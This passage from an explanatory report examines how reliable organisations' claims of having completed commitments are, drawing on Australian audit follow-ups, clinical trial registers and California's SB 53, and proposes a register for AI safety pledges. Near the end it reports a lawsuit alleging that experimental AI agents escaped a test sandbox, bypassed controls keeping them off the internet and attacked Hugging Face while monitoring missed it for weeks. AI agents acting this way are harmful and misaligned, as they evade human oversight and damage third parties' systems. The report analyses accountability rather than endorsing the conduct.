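Partial action was more common. ANAO had recommended that the NIAA find ways to validate the performance data it received from the organisations it funds. The agency added four questions to its template for site visits and amended an existing one. None tested whether the data were reliable, and staff still didn't have to ask for a sample. The NIAA had also agreed to adopt performance measures that could be used to assess outcomes. It wrote 16, of which the auditors considered two appropriate. The other 14 tracked what the agency delivered rather than the results.

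In the strangest closure, the NIAA had agreed to revise a plan for the same housing programme. It discussed amendments with the territory's government, then decided that "it would not be practical to amend the Implementation plan" and closed the recommendation. Its register recorded the recommendation as implemented, although GAO's second label is meant for such cases.

ANAO's audit of Defence is good evidence that a claim can be badly documented and still be mostly true. ANAO found that Defence's own audit division had closed eight of the 14 recommendations on insufficient evidence, but that only three of the 14 were partly implemented or not implemented. Defence must therefore have at least largely implemented five or more of the eight.

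Asking for evidence can be enough to expose a false claim of completion. Between September 2021 and September 2022, Indigenous Business Australia marked six items in its register as "completed", three of them with no update beyond the original recommendation and response. When its audit committee later asked for evidence, staff produced it for five items and reopened the sixth. The NIAA's audit committee demanded less, agreeing to close 11 recommendations after seeing the closure report for only one of them. Its minutes recorded just the number closed.

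In other cases the agency acted and then stopped. The NIAA had agreed to publish certain procurement policies and employment results every year. It published them in August 2020, closed the recommendation that November, and had not updated them four years later. It also wrote a risk plan for the housing programme in May 2022 and closed the related recommendation in June, but then skipped most of the plan's monthly reviews.

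The overturn rate can include claims that were accurate when made, because a control may lapse later. In November 2020, the NIAA could truthfully have said that it had published that year's results, but it was wrong to treat a yearly duty as complete after one year. If an agency instead ran a control for three years and dropped it in the fourth, its original claim would have been accurate, but an auditor in the fifth year might still mark the recommendation down.

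### How the choice of cases affects the rate

ANAO didn't choose the 103 claims at random. For its 2024 audit, it selected 31 of 71 recommendations, leaving out recent ones so that agencies would have had time to finish. It audited the industry department at a parliamentary committee's request, after earlier audits found serious faults in the department's procurement and regulation. In March 2025 the committee doubted that the department had shown "a genuine intent" to implement all the recommendations on regulation.

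The department did better than Defence or the NIAA, although one would expect a department chosen for those reasons to do badly. Perhaps this was because it knew the auditors were likely to return. A troubled agency may have more to hide, but it also has more reason to get its claims right, so it isn't obvious whether choosing such agencies raises or lowers the rate of overturned claims.

A long wait before the follow-up audit lets an agency finish late and still pass, although it also gives finished work time to lapse. Agencies also make improvements while the auditors are there, as ANAO observed in 89% of its performance audits in 2024–25. A claim that was false at closure can therefore be true by the time the auditors assess it.

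The results also cluster by agency. A 2020 audit of four education and health bodies found that they had implemented all 33 recommendations it examined, some of them from parliamentary committees, while the NIAA fell well short on more than half of its 11. ANAO may have checked the four bodies less thoroughly, because its overall conclusion on them used the negative wording that accountants use for limited assurance ("Nothing came to the ANAO's attention"). Either way, we can learn much less about government as a whole from 103 claims by a handful of agencies than from 103 chosen at random.

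The count also depends on which commitments are included. When the NIAA agreed to some recommendations, it offered to do more than the auditors asked. If those extra commitments counted, it would have fully met its commitments on only two of 11 recommendations instead of four.

### Why the rate doesn't transfer to AI companies

The auditors usually wrote these recommendations with a later check in mind, and each agency agreed to them in a report to Parliament. AI companies' pledges are often too vague for an auditor to overturn a claim that they were implemented, so a low overturn rate among AI companies might mean only that the companies promised very little.

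Australian agencies also know that the auditors can compel them to hand over information. ANAO used its information-gathering and access powers 11 times for the audits it published in 2024–25, mostly to settle doubts about secrecy and privacy rules. An average audit took about 11 months and cost A$571,000. Most AI companies don't expect a line in a progress report to get that sort of scrutiny, so they may take less care over it.

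Other differences favour the companies. Engineers can often switch on a safeguard faster than a federal agency can renegotiate a housing plan with another government. Companies also choose which measures to report, whereas a department has to account for every recommendation. If companies report mainly finished measures, their published claims will be more reliable than the departments', but readers will learn less about the measures left out.

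Most of the recommendations concerned procurement, record keeping and performance measures, and self-reports about security may be less reliable. According to the Australian Parliament's public accounts committee (JCPAA), its then chair, Julian Hill, said the Auditor-General had found "a persistent optimism bias" in how agencies report their own cyber security compliance. Those reports are closer to what AI companies report about protecting their model weights, but Hill's remark doesn't include a rate.

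### What an unchecked "implemented" is worth

If an AI company published a list of 20 safety measures and marked all of them "implemented", at the Australian rates about 12 would be fully in place, three largely, four partly and one not at all. That is reason to doubt some of the company's claims, but not to dismiss the list as publicity, since three-quarters of the Australian claims were at least largely true.

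Because AI companies differ from Australian departments, the reader should also be ready to abandon that 75% quickly. One way is to count the Australian record as if it were only eight cases, six of which held up. The starting estimate is still 75%, but new evidence can now move it. If a reviewer picks five of the company's 20 measures at random and finds that all five are at least largely in place, the estimate for each of the other 15 becomes:

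(6 + 5) ÷ (8 + 5) = 11 ÷ 13 ≈ 85%

The table compares this with giving the Australian record its full weight of 103 cases, 77 of which held up.

| Result of checking five measures | Australian record counts as 8 cases | Australian record counts as 103 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold up | 85% | 76% |
| Three hold up | 69% | 74% |
| One holds up | 54% | 72% |

With the full weight, the reader would still give the unchecked claims a 72% chance of being true after four of the five had failed, which is hardly sensible. The choice of eight is a judgement, and someone who thinks AI companies behave much like government departments could reasonably choose 20. The calculation also requires the reviewer, not the company, to choose the five measures.

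## What clinical trial registration shows about status claims

Follow-up audits cost too much to check more than a few claims of completion. Medicine has a much cheaper method. Researchers enter a trial's plan and dates in a public register, ideally before the trial begins, and anyone can later compare the entry with what the researchers did. Such comparisons work well for spotting late results, but rather badly for finding out whether a trial has finished.

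### Why researchers register trials

Suppose twenty teams each test a drug that has no effect, using a statistical test that gives a false positive one time in twenty. On average, one team will get a favourable result by luck. If that team publishes and the other nineteen don't, doctors will read that the drug works. A register that lists all twenty trials from the start at least lets them see that nineteen results are missing.

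The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2026 that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. The public record therefore overrepresents successes, which can make medical products look safer or more effective than they are.

The main American register is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the National Library of Medicine runs. Six parts of a record matter most for checking status claims.

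| Part of the record | What it contains | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | "NCT" and eight digits | Find the same trial in papers and other registers |
| Planned outcomes | What the researchers will measure, and when | Compare the plan with the published results |
| Dates | Start and completion, marked as anticipated or actual | Work out when results are due |
| Status | For example recruiting, completed, or terminated (stopped early) | Compare it with the dates and with publications |
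| Verification date | When the research team last confirmed the record | Find neglected records |
| Edit history | Earlier versions of the record, with dates | See whether a date or an outcome has changed |

ClinicalTrials.gov includes an edit history with each trial's record, whereas people who track AI pledges have to build one themselves by saving old copies of companies' policies.

The site also marks a trial's status as "unknown" if it was last listed as unfinished, its completion date has passed, and nobody has verified the status for two years. *Repurposing of NKA inhibitors (‘cardiac glycosides’)*, a review of research on a family of heart drugs, quotes this definition. The review found 38 trials with this label and 214 completed ones.

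This rule would be easy to copy for AI safety. A company that described a measure as "in progress" in 2024 can leave the words on its website indefinitely, and readers can't tell whether anyone still vouches for them. Changing the label to "unknown" would withdraw a claim that nobody has renewed, without accusing the company of anything. But two years would be far too long for AI companies, which may replace their models several times in that period.

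### The US deadline for results

A 2007 US law requires a trial's sponsor, the organisation in charge of it, to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date. This is the date of the last participant's final visit for measuring the main outcome. The law covers trials of FDA-regulated products, except the earliest studies, and sponsors can apply for more time if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

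Officials took a decade to publish a rule defining which trials had to report results under the law. Until then, researchers measuring compliance included trials that didn't have to report, according to DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

The penalties for failing to post clinical trials or their results look severe. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the FDA first gives a sponsor 30 days to correct a suspected violation. If the data are still missing, it publishes a Notice of Noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that, it can seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in a proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day. At those rates,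 a sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.4 million. FDA slides also list injunctions, criminal prosecution and action on grant funding as possible consequences.

A sponsor breaks the law if it fails to report required results, fails to register a trial, or knowingly submits false or misleading information, according to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement.

### How often the status is wrong

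Jones, Safferman and colleagues (2017), in *Discrepancies between ClinicalTrials.gov recruitment status and actual trial status*, took a random sample of phase 2 to 4 trials registered between 2010 and 2012. For each trial listed as ongoing, two investigators searched the medical literature for evidence that it had finished. They found published results from the completed trial for 34 of the 92 trials listed as ongoing (37%). The true error rate was probably higher, because this method can't detect finished trials with no published results.

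Another way to find errors is to compare two registers. Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, matched 10,492 trials that appeared on both ClinicalTrials.gov and the European Union's register. For 16.2% of them, one register listed the trial as completed and the other as ongoing. Nine in ten of these trials were listed as completed on the American register and ongoing on the European one, most likely because sponsors had updated only the American register.

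The European register has a separate entry for each country and no overall status, so Fleminger and Goldacre normally counted a trial as completed only if every country's entry agreed. One neglected Belgian entry could therefore make a whole trial look unfinished. This probably explains part of the gap, but the neglected entry would still be wrong.

Someone checking an AI company could use the same method, because companies describe the same measures in system cards, risk reports and answers to the OECD. If one document describes a safeguard as running and another of the same date describes it as planned, at least one is wrong, and the checker can see this without inside access.

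In both studies, the usual error was to list a finished trial as unfinished, which is the opposite of overstated completion. Much of this is probably neglect, since somebody has to log in and update the status. Sponsors also have little reason to hurry, because results are due within a year of a trial's completion. AI companies usually have an incentive to mark a measure as done too early. A register of AI pledges should therefore create the same incentive as the trial rules by requiring evidence soon after a company reports that a measure is in operation.

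Trials that stop early are a closer parallel to overstated completion. *Premature trial discontinuation often not accurately reflected in registries* (Alturki, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2017) identified 173 randomised trials that had stopped early, according to their published papers. Registers labelled only 77 of them (45%) as discontinued and about 40% as "completed". Some researchers may have thought "completed" meant only that the work had ended. But 16% of the 173 trials had stopped because of harm to participants, which a "completed" label would not reveal. Labelling improved over the study period.

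A study of early COVID-19 research, *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, followed 490 registered trials for two years and concluded that 66.7% of the records were out of date. That figure is probably too high because it includes every trial listed as "not recruiting", and a trial can stop recruiting while still following its patients. A safer figure is the 36.1% that were still listed as recruiting after their completion dates.

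### How many trials report their results

Status fields are unreliable, but readers can fairly easily check whether a sponsor has posted results. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) began with 11,531 trials listed as completed and could establish that results were due for 7,274. Sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of these.

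DeVito and colleagues repeated the exercise in the United States. They downloaded all of ClinicalTrials.gov at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019, and excluded any trial whose legal status or due date they couldn't establish. On 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials.

| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted within the year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
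| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The deadline clearly affected sponsors' behaviour. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, especially from companies, but the median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. Once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This suggests that a deadline mostly helps sponsors who already intend to comply.

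Companies still did better overall than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The researchers thought experience and good internal procedures might explain this. The US government's own trials were on time least often, at 31.4%.

More recent figures are somewhat better but hard to compare. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. An independent tracking tool put the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be reported. Both figures are lower than the 36.2% missing in 2019. But sponsors have had years to submit overdue results for older trials, so the share could fall even if they were no more punctual than before.

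*Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that in Europe, sponsors posted only 48% of results within the legal time limit, and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. The 2018 study measured compliance differently, so its similar percentage doesn't prove that compliance hasn't changed.

### Finding late results by computer

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, where Goldacre's team works, runs a website called TrialsTracker that checks the American deadline automatically. In outline, its software does the following:

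1. Download the public records from ClinicalTrials.gov.
2. Select the trials that the law appears to cover.
3. Add a year to each trial's primary completion date, unless the sponsor has permission to report later.
4. Check whether the sponsor has submitted results.
5. If it hasn't and the date has passed, list the trial as overdue, with the sponsor's name and the number of days.

The institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* page also adds up the fines that the US government could have imposed. In November 2026 the institute was updating the data weekly. The page has a separate label for overdue trials with cancelled results, so a sponsor can't stop a trial from counting as overdue by submitting results and then withdrawing them.

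TrialsTracker doesn't need sponsors to cooperate. Companies could leave the Brennan Center's letters about election pledges unanswered, but a sponsor can't avoid TrialsTracker by ignoring an email, because the software looks for missing documents. It also treats every sponsor alike, and running it on one more trial costs almost nothing.

It can do this only because officials decided beforehand which trials have to report, when, and where. The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework also had a due date, but most of the White House pledges did not.

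Under the law, sponsors also can't use their own inaccurate records as an excuse. DeVito and colleagues explain that a sponsor is responsible for the accuracy of its entry and is liable based on what it entered, even if the information is out of date. A sponsor that forgets to correct a completion date can be in breach because it appears to be late. This seems harsh, but without it sponsors could answer every overdue notice by disputing the date.

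Automatic checks can also be unfair if they allow no time for routine updates. *Computerized monitoring of COVID-19 trials, studies and registries in ClinicalTrials.gov registry* found 106 studies that were past their primary completion date but still listed as ongoing. Sponsors normally have 30 days to update a record after a change, and allowing for that period left only 12 studies. A pledge register that flagged companies the morning after a deadline would produce many similar false alarms.

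Publicity alone has a limited effect. DeVito and colleagues made their method public in February 2018, and the share of trials that reported on time stopped rising that July. They still expected public audits to help a little, but thought compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines.

### Eight notices and no fines

In April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices sent by the FDA since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The column for fines was empty in a July 2026 copy of the FDA's list of formal notices. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

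The formal notices seem to prompt responses. The list records a response letter in six of the eight cases, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. These are too few cases to prove much, but they suggest that the FDA could get more results by sending more notices, even without a fine.

An FDA official told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but sponsors of ordinary trials can work out that they are unlikely to hear from the agency. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to issue fines. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices.

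On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. According to TranspariMED, the agency had not simply enforced the law on all of them because the public record doesn't always show whether the law covers a trial, so staff have to search the files case by case. The messages asked sponsors to check whether they had complied, which shifted the first part of that work to them.

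TranspariMED had recommended this approach and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results. Its founder, Till Bruckner, says similar reminders have worked well in Europe. But Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this". TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check how many have since published, which should provide better evidence than either side has now.

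Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The headline may make these letters sound more severe than they are. In its letter to Duchesnay, about a trial of a morning-sickness drug in pregnant adolescents, the FDA refers to "potential noncompliance" and asks the company to check its records, which fits a preliminary notice rather than a formal finding.

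### When researchers switch outcomes

A researcher can finish a trial and publish on time, but report something other than what the trial set out to measure. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks favourable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results will therefore often find a success. A registered plan lets readers see which outcome the researchers chose beforehand.

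Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading medical journals were enforcing CONSORT, a standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes. All five journals had endorsed it. The team compared the published outcomes of 67 trials with each trial's protocol or register entry. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, a later study by other researchers, the papers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial.

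Not every switch was an attempt to deceive. A secondary outcome may go into a later paper, and researchers sometimes have good reasons to measure something new. CONSORT allows such changes as long as the authors declare them. The totals also don't distinguish main outcomes from minor ones, so the average trial may look worse than it was.

The COMPare team found 58 trials that needed correcting and sent a letter about each one to the journal as the papers came out. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Some journals printed all the letters they received and others printed none. The team found that editors often misunderstood the standard their journals had endorsed.

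In a second paper called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed authors' replies and found that many authors contradicted CONSORT or made mistakes about it. For example, some thought it acceptable to settle the outcomes after the trial had begun, or did not see why a paper should mention that the outcomes had changed.

AI companies can switch outcomes too. A company might promise to measure how much its model helps a beginner make a pathogen, find the experiment slow and expensive, and publish scores on a multiple-choice biology test instead. It could still truthfully report that it had tested the model for biological risk. If the company had registered the original experiment, readers could notice the switch and ask for the reason. But someone has to compare the published results with the registration, and someone has to publish that comparison. COMPare shows that even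 respected journals with a written standard were often unwilling to publish it.

### What a register can't catch

Sponsors enter their own status and dates, so a trial record is still a self-report. Staff at the National Library of Medicine review entries for quality, but while they can spot an empty field or an impossible number, they cannot tell whether the last patient was seen on the date given. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment*, a study of surgical trials, notes that its authors knew of no research validating the register's data on study duration. Enrolment figures are more reliable, and the same study cites comparisons in which the registered figures differed from published ones in only 2–3% of trials.

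Registration is also less useful if it comes late. US law allows sponsors to register up to 21 days after they enrol the first participant, and some wait far longer. In the study of 490 COVID-19 trials, 24.3% of the records had never changed since registration, and 12.6% of those were already marked "completed". If these records are right, about 15 sponsors registered their trials only after finishing them. They could therefore have seen the results before choosing which outcomes to register.

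Like a trial sponsor that registers late, an AI company that registered a safety measure after building it could choose a test that the measure had already passed. The registration date would show that the entry was late, so a reader should give it less weight. A late entry would still be better than none, because it would fix the test from then on.

### A sample entry for a safety pledge

The entry below is for an invented company that has promised to protect its unreleased model weights from insiders. It covers only one measure, because a single entry for "insider protection" would be too vague to test.

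| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIS-00412 |
| Pledge in the company's words | "We will protect unreleased model weights from insiders", 11 January 2027 |
| Measure | End a departing person's access to the weights within 24 hours |
| Scope | All employees and contractors, and every system that holds unreleased weights, including backups |
| Person responsible | The head of security, by name |
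| Start of operation | 1 July 2027 (anticipated) |
| Completion test | From 1 July to 30 September 2027, every departing person lost access within 24 hours, according to payroll records, contractor records and system logs |
| Evidence due | 31 October 2027, then a month after the end of every quarter |
| Evidence for the public | Number of departures, number over the limit, longest delay |
| Evidence in confidence | The leaving dates and logs, for a named outside reviewer |
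| Status | Planned |
| Last verified | 11 January 2027; the status becomes "unknown" after 100 days without confirmation |
| Earlier versions | None |

If the evidence field was empty on 1 November 2027, a program could flag the entry, ideally after a short grace period. If the company moved the start of operation to October, the old date would stay in the version history. If the security team lost interest and nobody confirmed the entry, its status would automatically change to "unknown".

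Suppose the company instead reported on time that 96 people had left and three had kept their access too long. It would have failed its own test but reported its progress honestly, and the register should record both facts. If the register showed only the failure, companies would learn to hide the next one. If the company falsely reported that nobody had exceeded the limit, the program would detect nothing wrong. Only the outside reviewer could discover the false report, by reading the logs.

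This public entry would reveal a time limit and three numbers, which are of little use to someone trying to copy the weights, though companies might object that it would help thieves. Publishing the rules that trigger an alert would be much more dangerous, so details like that belong in the confidential part.

Getting AI companies to register demanding pledges would be harder than getting medical researchers to register trials. Medical researchers register partly because the law requires it and partly because leading journals refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI companies don't need a journal's approval to release a model. If registration were voluntary, the most careful companies would supply most of the entries, and also most of the public failures. A large customer, such as a government department, could reduce this problem by buying only from companies that register their pledges.

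### Where a safeguard differs from a trial

Once the last participant in a trial has made their last visit, the status "completed" stays true, and the sponsor has to submit one set of results to the register. A safeguard, however, has to keep working, so the sample entry requires evidence every quarter, much as an auditor would when testing operating effectiveness.

Repeated deadlines make a perfect record much harder. A company with a 95% chance of filing each quarterly report on time has only a 54% chance of filing every report on time for three years (0.95¹²). Readers should therefore look at how often a company is late and by how much, rather than treat one missed date as a broken pledge.

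Researchers should avoid changing a trial's main outcome halfway through, but a security team may have to change a safeguard as soon as someone finds a way around it. A pledge register has to accept such changes quickly, with a reason and a date, and some reasons will have to stay confidential until the team has fixed the weakness. This makes it easier for companies to weaken a safeguard and call it an update, so the outside reviewer should read the logs and also compare the old and new tests.

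Finally, hospitals, ethics committees and participants all know that a trial took place, and any of them could contradict a false entry. An insider-threat programme has almost no outside witnesses, so it would be sensible to start a register with pledges that leave public traces, such as publishing a model report or opening a bug bounty.

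## Laws against false claims of compliance

For most of the period since 2023, an AI company that misreported a safety measure risked little more than embarrassment, unless it had also misled customers or investors. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans false statements about whether they have done so.

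### What SB 53 requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the rules that matter most for status claims. A "large frontier developer", one with a very capable model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. Companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would protect against insiders, and a large developer must now describe that protection publicly and carry it out as described.

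The company must also publish a report with each new model, which can be part of the system card. In this report, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and list the other steps it took under its framework. SB 53 therefore makes some status claims compulsory. But it covers only catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would not normally apply to a false claim about watermarks.

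SB 53 also bans a large developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about how far it has implemented or followed its framework. The word "misleading" extends the ban to some statements that are literally true, such as an accurate summary of a policy that leads readers to think staff follow it when they don't. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, so a company that says a control is in place a few days before it is has probably not broken the law.

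The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief therefore isn't enough if nobody took reasonable care to check it. This addresses much of the worry that a test of intent rewards managers for not asking questions.

Suppose a company's framework promises to end a departing person's access to model weights within 24 hours. During the year, 40 people leave, and nine of them keep their access for longer than that. The table shows how the law would probably apply to four statements the company might publish.

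| What the company publishes | Did it follow its framework? | Did it make an illegal statement? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine of 40 people kept their access too long" | No | No |
| "We met our 24-hour limit", though nobody had checked | No | Probably, since the claim wasn't reasonable |
| The same claim, after a careful check of logs with a hidden fault | No | Probably not, because of the good-faith exception |
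| "We have strong protections against insiders" | No | Hard to prove either way |

The good-faith exception covers only statements. In all four cases the company has still failed to follow its framework, and the company that reports the nine late removals has also given the state evidence of that failure.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can therefore compare the public and private versions long after publication. METR could make such a comparison at Anthropic only because the company agreed.

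The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project can complain, but it can't sue the company under this provision or force it to hand over records.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

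The law had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without these safeguards.

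OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards weren't required. According to the safety report it published with the model, they are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

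The two sides therefore disagree about when the duty begins, and a finding about which safeguards OpenAI had in place would not by itself settle the dispute.

| What triggers the duty | Did the model meet the trigger? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone | Yes, by OpenAI's own classification | OpenAI broke its framework unless the safeguards were in place |
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | No, according to OpenAI | The safeguards weren't due |
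| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy, if OpenAI's tests missed the autonomy | Yes | The safeguards were due, though OpenAI may have believed otherwise in good faith |

On the first reading, OpenAI is in a weak position. It had itself classified the model as high risk, and it reportedly replied that it didn't need the safeguards, without claiming to have had them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

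Under OpenAI's interpretation, the case depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which nobody can yet do well. The company said it had no definitive way to assess it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's result, but a high rank among AI models doesn't establish that a model has passed the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

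The timing also counts against OpenAI, because a company that clarifies a rule on the day it needs the clarification will be suspected of choosing the convenient meaning. Emails or drafts from before the model existed would be the best evidence of how OpenAI's staff understood the rule. The attorney general could demand them, but the office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the framework before the release. Under the California Business and Professions Code, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

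OpenAI also told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". This status claim would be false if the Midas Project is right about the trigger and the missing safeguards. The good-faith exception might still excuse the statement, because OpenAI had at least given a reason for its reading, but it would not excuse a failure to install the safeguards.

### California's suit against OpenAI

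On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older, broader laws, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

The suit concerns OpenAI's tests of experimental models. In July, AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. The parties therefore agree that the attack happened, but not that OpenAI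 broke the law or misled anyone.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances about its testing were misleading. The complaint's introduction describes them in general terms.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the complaint | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models |
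| It monitored its models robustly and kept constant oversight of tests | It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Its test environments were secure enough to hold the models | Agents got out and attacked other organisations |

The middle row is the closest to overstated completion. A company that constantly monitors its tests should notice hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which is strong evidence that the monitoring did not work as described in July. Someone would still have to compare this evidence with OpenAI's exact words and their dates. The monitoring might have existed and failed, which would contradict the claim "we catch escapes" more clearly than the claim "we monitor our tests".

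Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, adds that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. If the report is correct, the alleged failure closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, though the suit's caption cites other laws.

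The third row depends even more on wording. The attack disproves a statement that the models can't get out of a sandbox, or isolated test environment, but not the statement "we test our models in sandboxes", because a sandbox can exist and still fail. The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI as describing the sandboxes as sufficiently fortified, but a court would need the original sentence.

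According to Xinhua, the complaint also says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A list of 27 is false only if the company presented it as complete. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may have discovered them after it published the list. Bonta's office says it can't tell how serious all the incidents were because OpenAI refused to give details.

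Even a plain denial can be accurate in one sense and still mislead. OpenAI said that the July attack had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if each company meant its own customers.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a fuller statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment. It also said it had engaged constructively with the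 attorney general.

Nearly everything on the list happened after the attack, so it can't show whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. The steps may still be useful, and a press statement isn't a full legal defence. The two sides also contradict each other on whether OpenAI cooperated. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of external messages. A judge could resolve this fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

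Bonta may find it easier to prove deception under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. The California Supreme Court held in 1983 that a business practice is fraudulent under that law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement, and the law has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53.

The penalties under the older law look much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two named defendants, the state would need 200 violations to reach $1 million. It might well find that many, because courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices,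 as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The case against OpenAI is only partly about false statements. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the allegations by law and lists several that don't depend on what OpenAI told the public, such as developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. Bonta could win on those allegations even if he loses on deception. Anyone who cites the outcome as proof that OpenAI did or didn't mislead the public will need to check which claims the court decided, and a settlement might decide none of them.

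### The SEC's cases on "AI washing"

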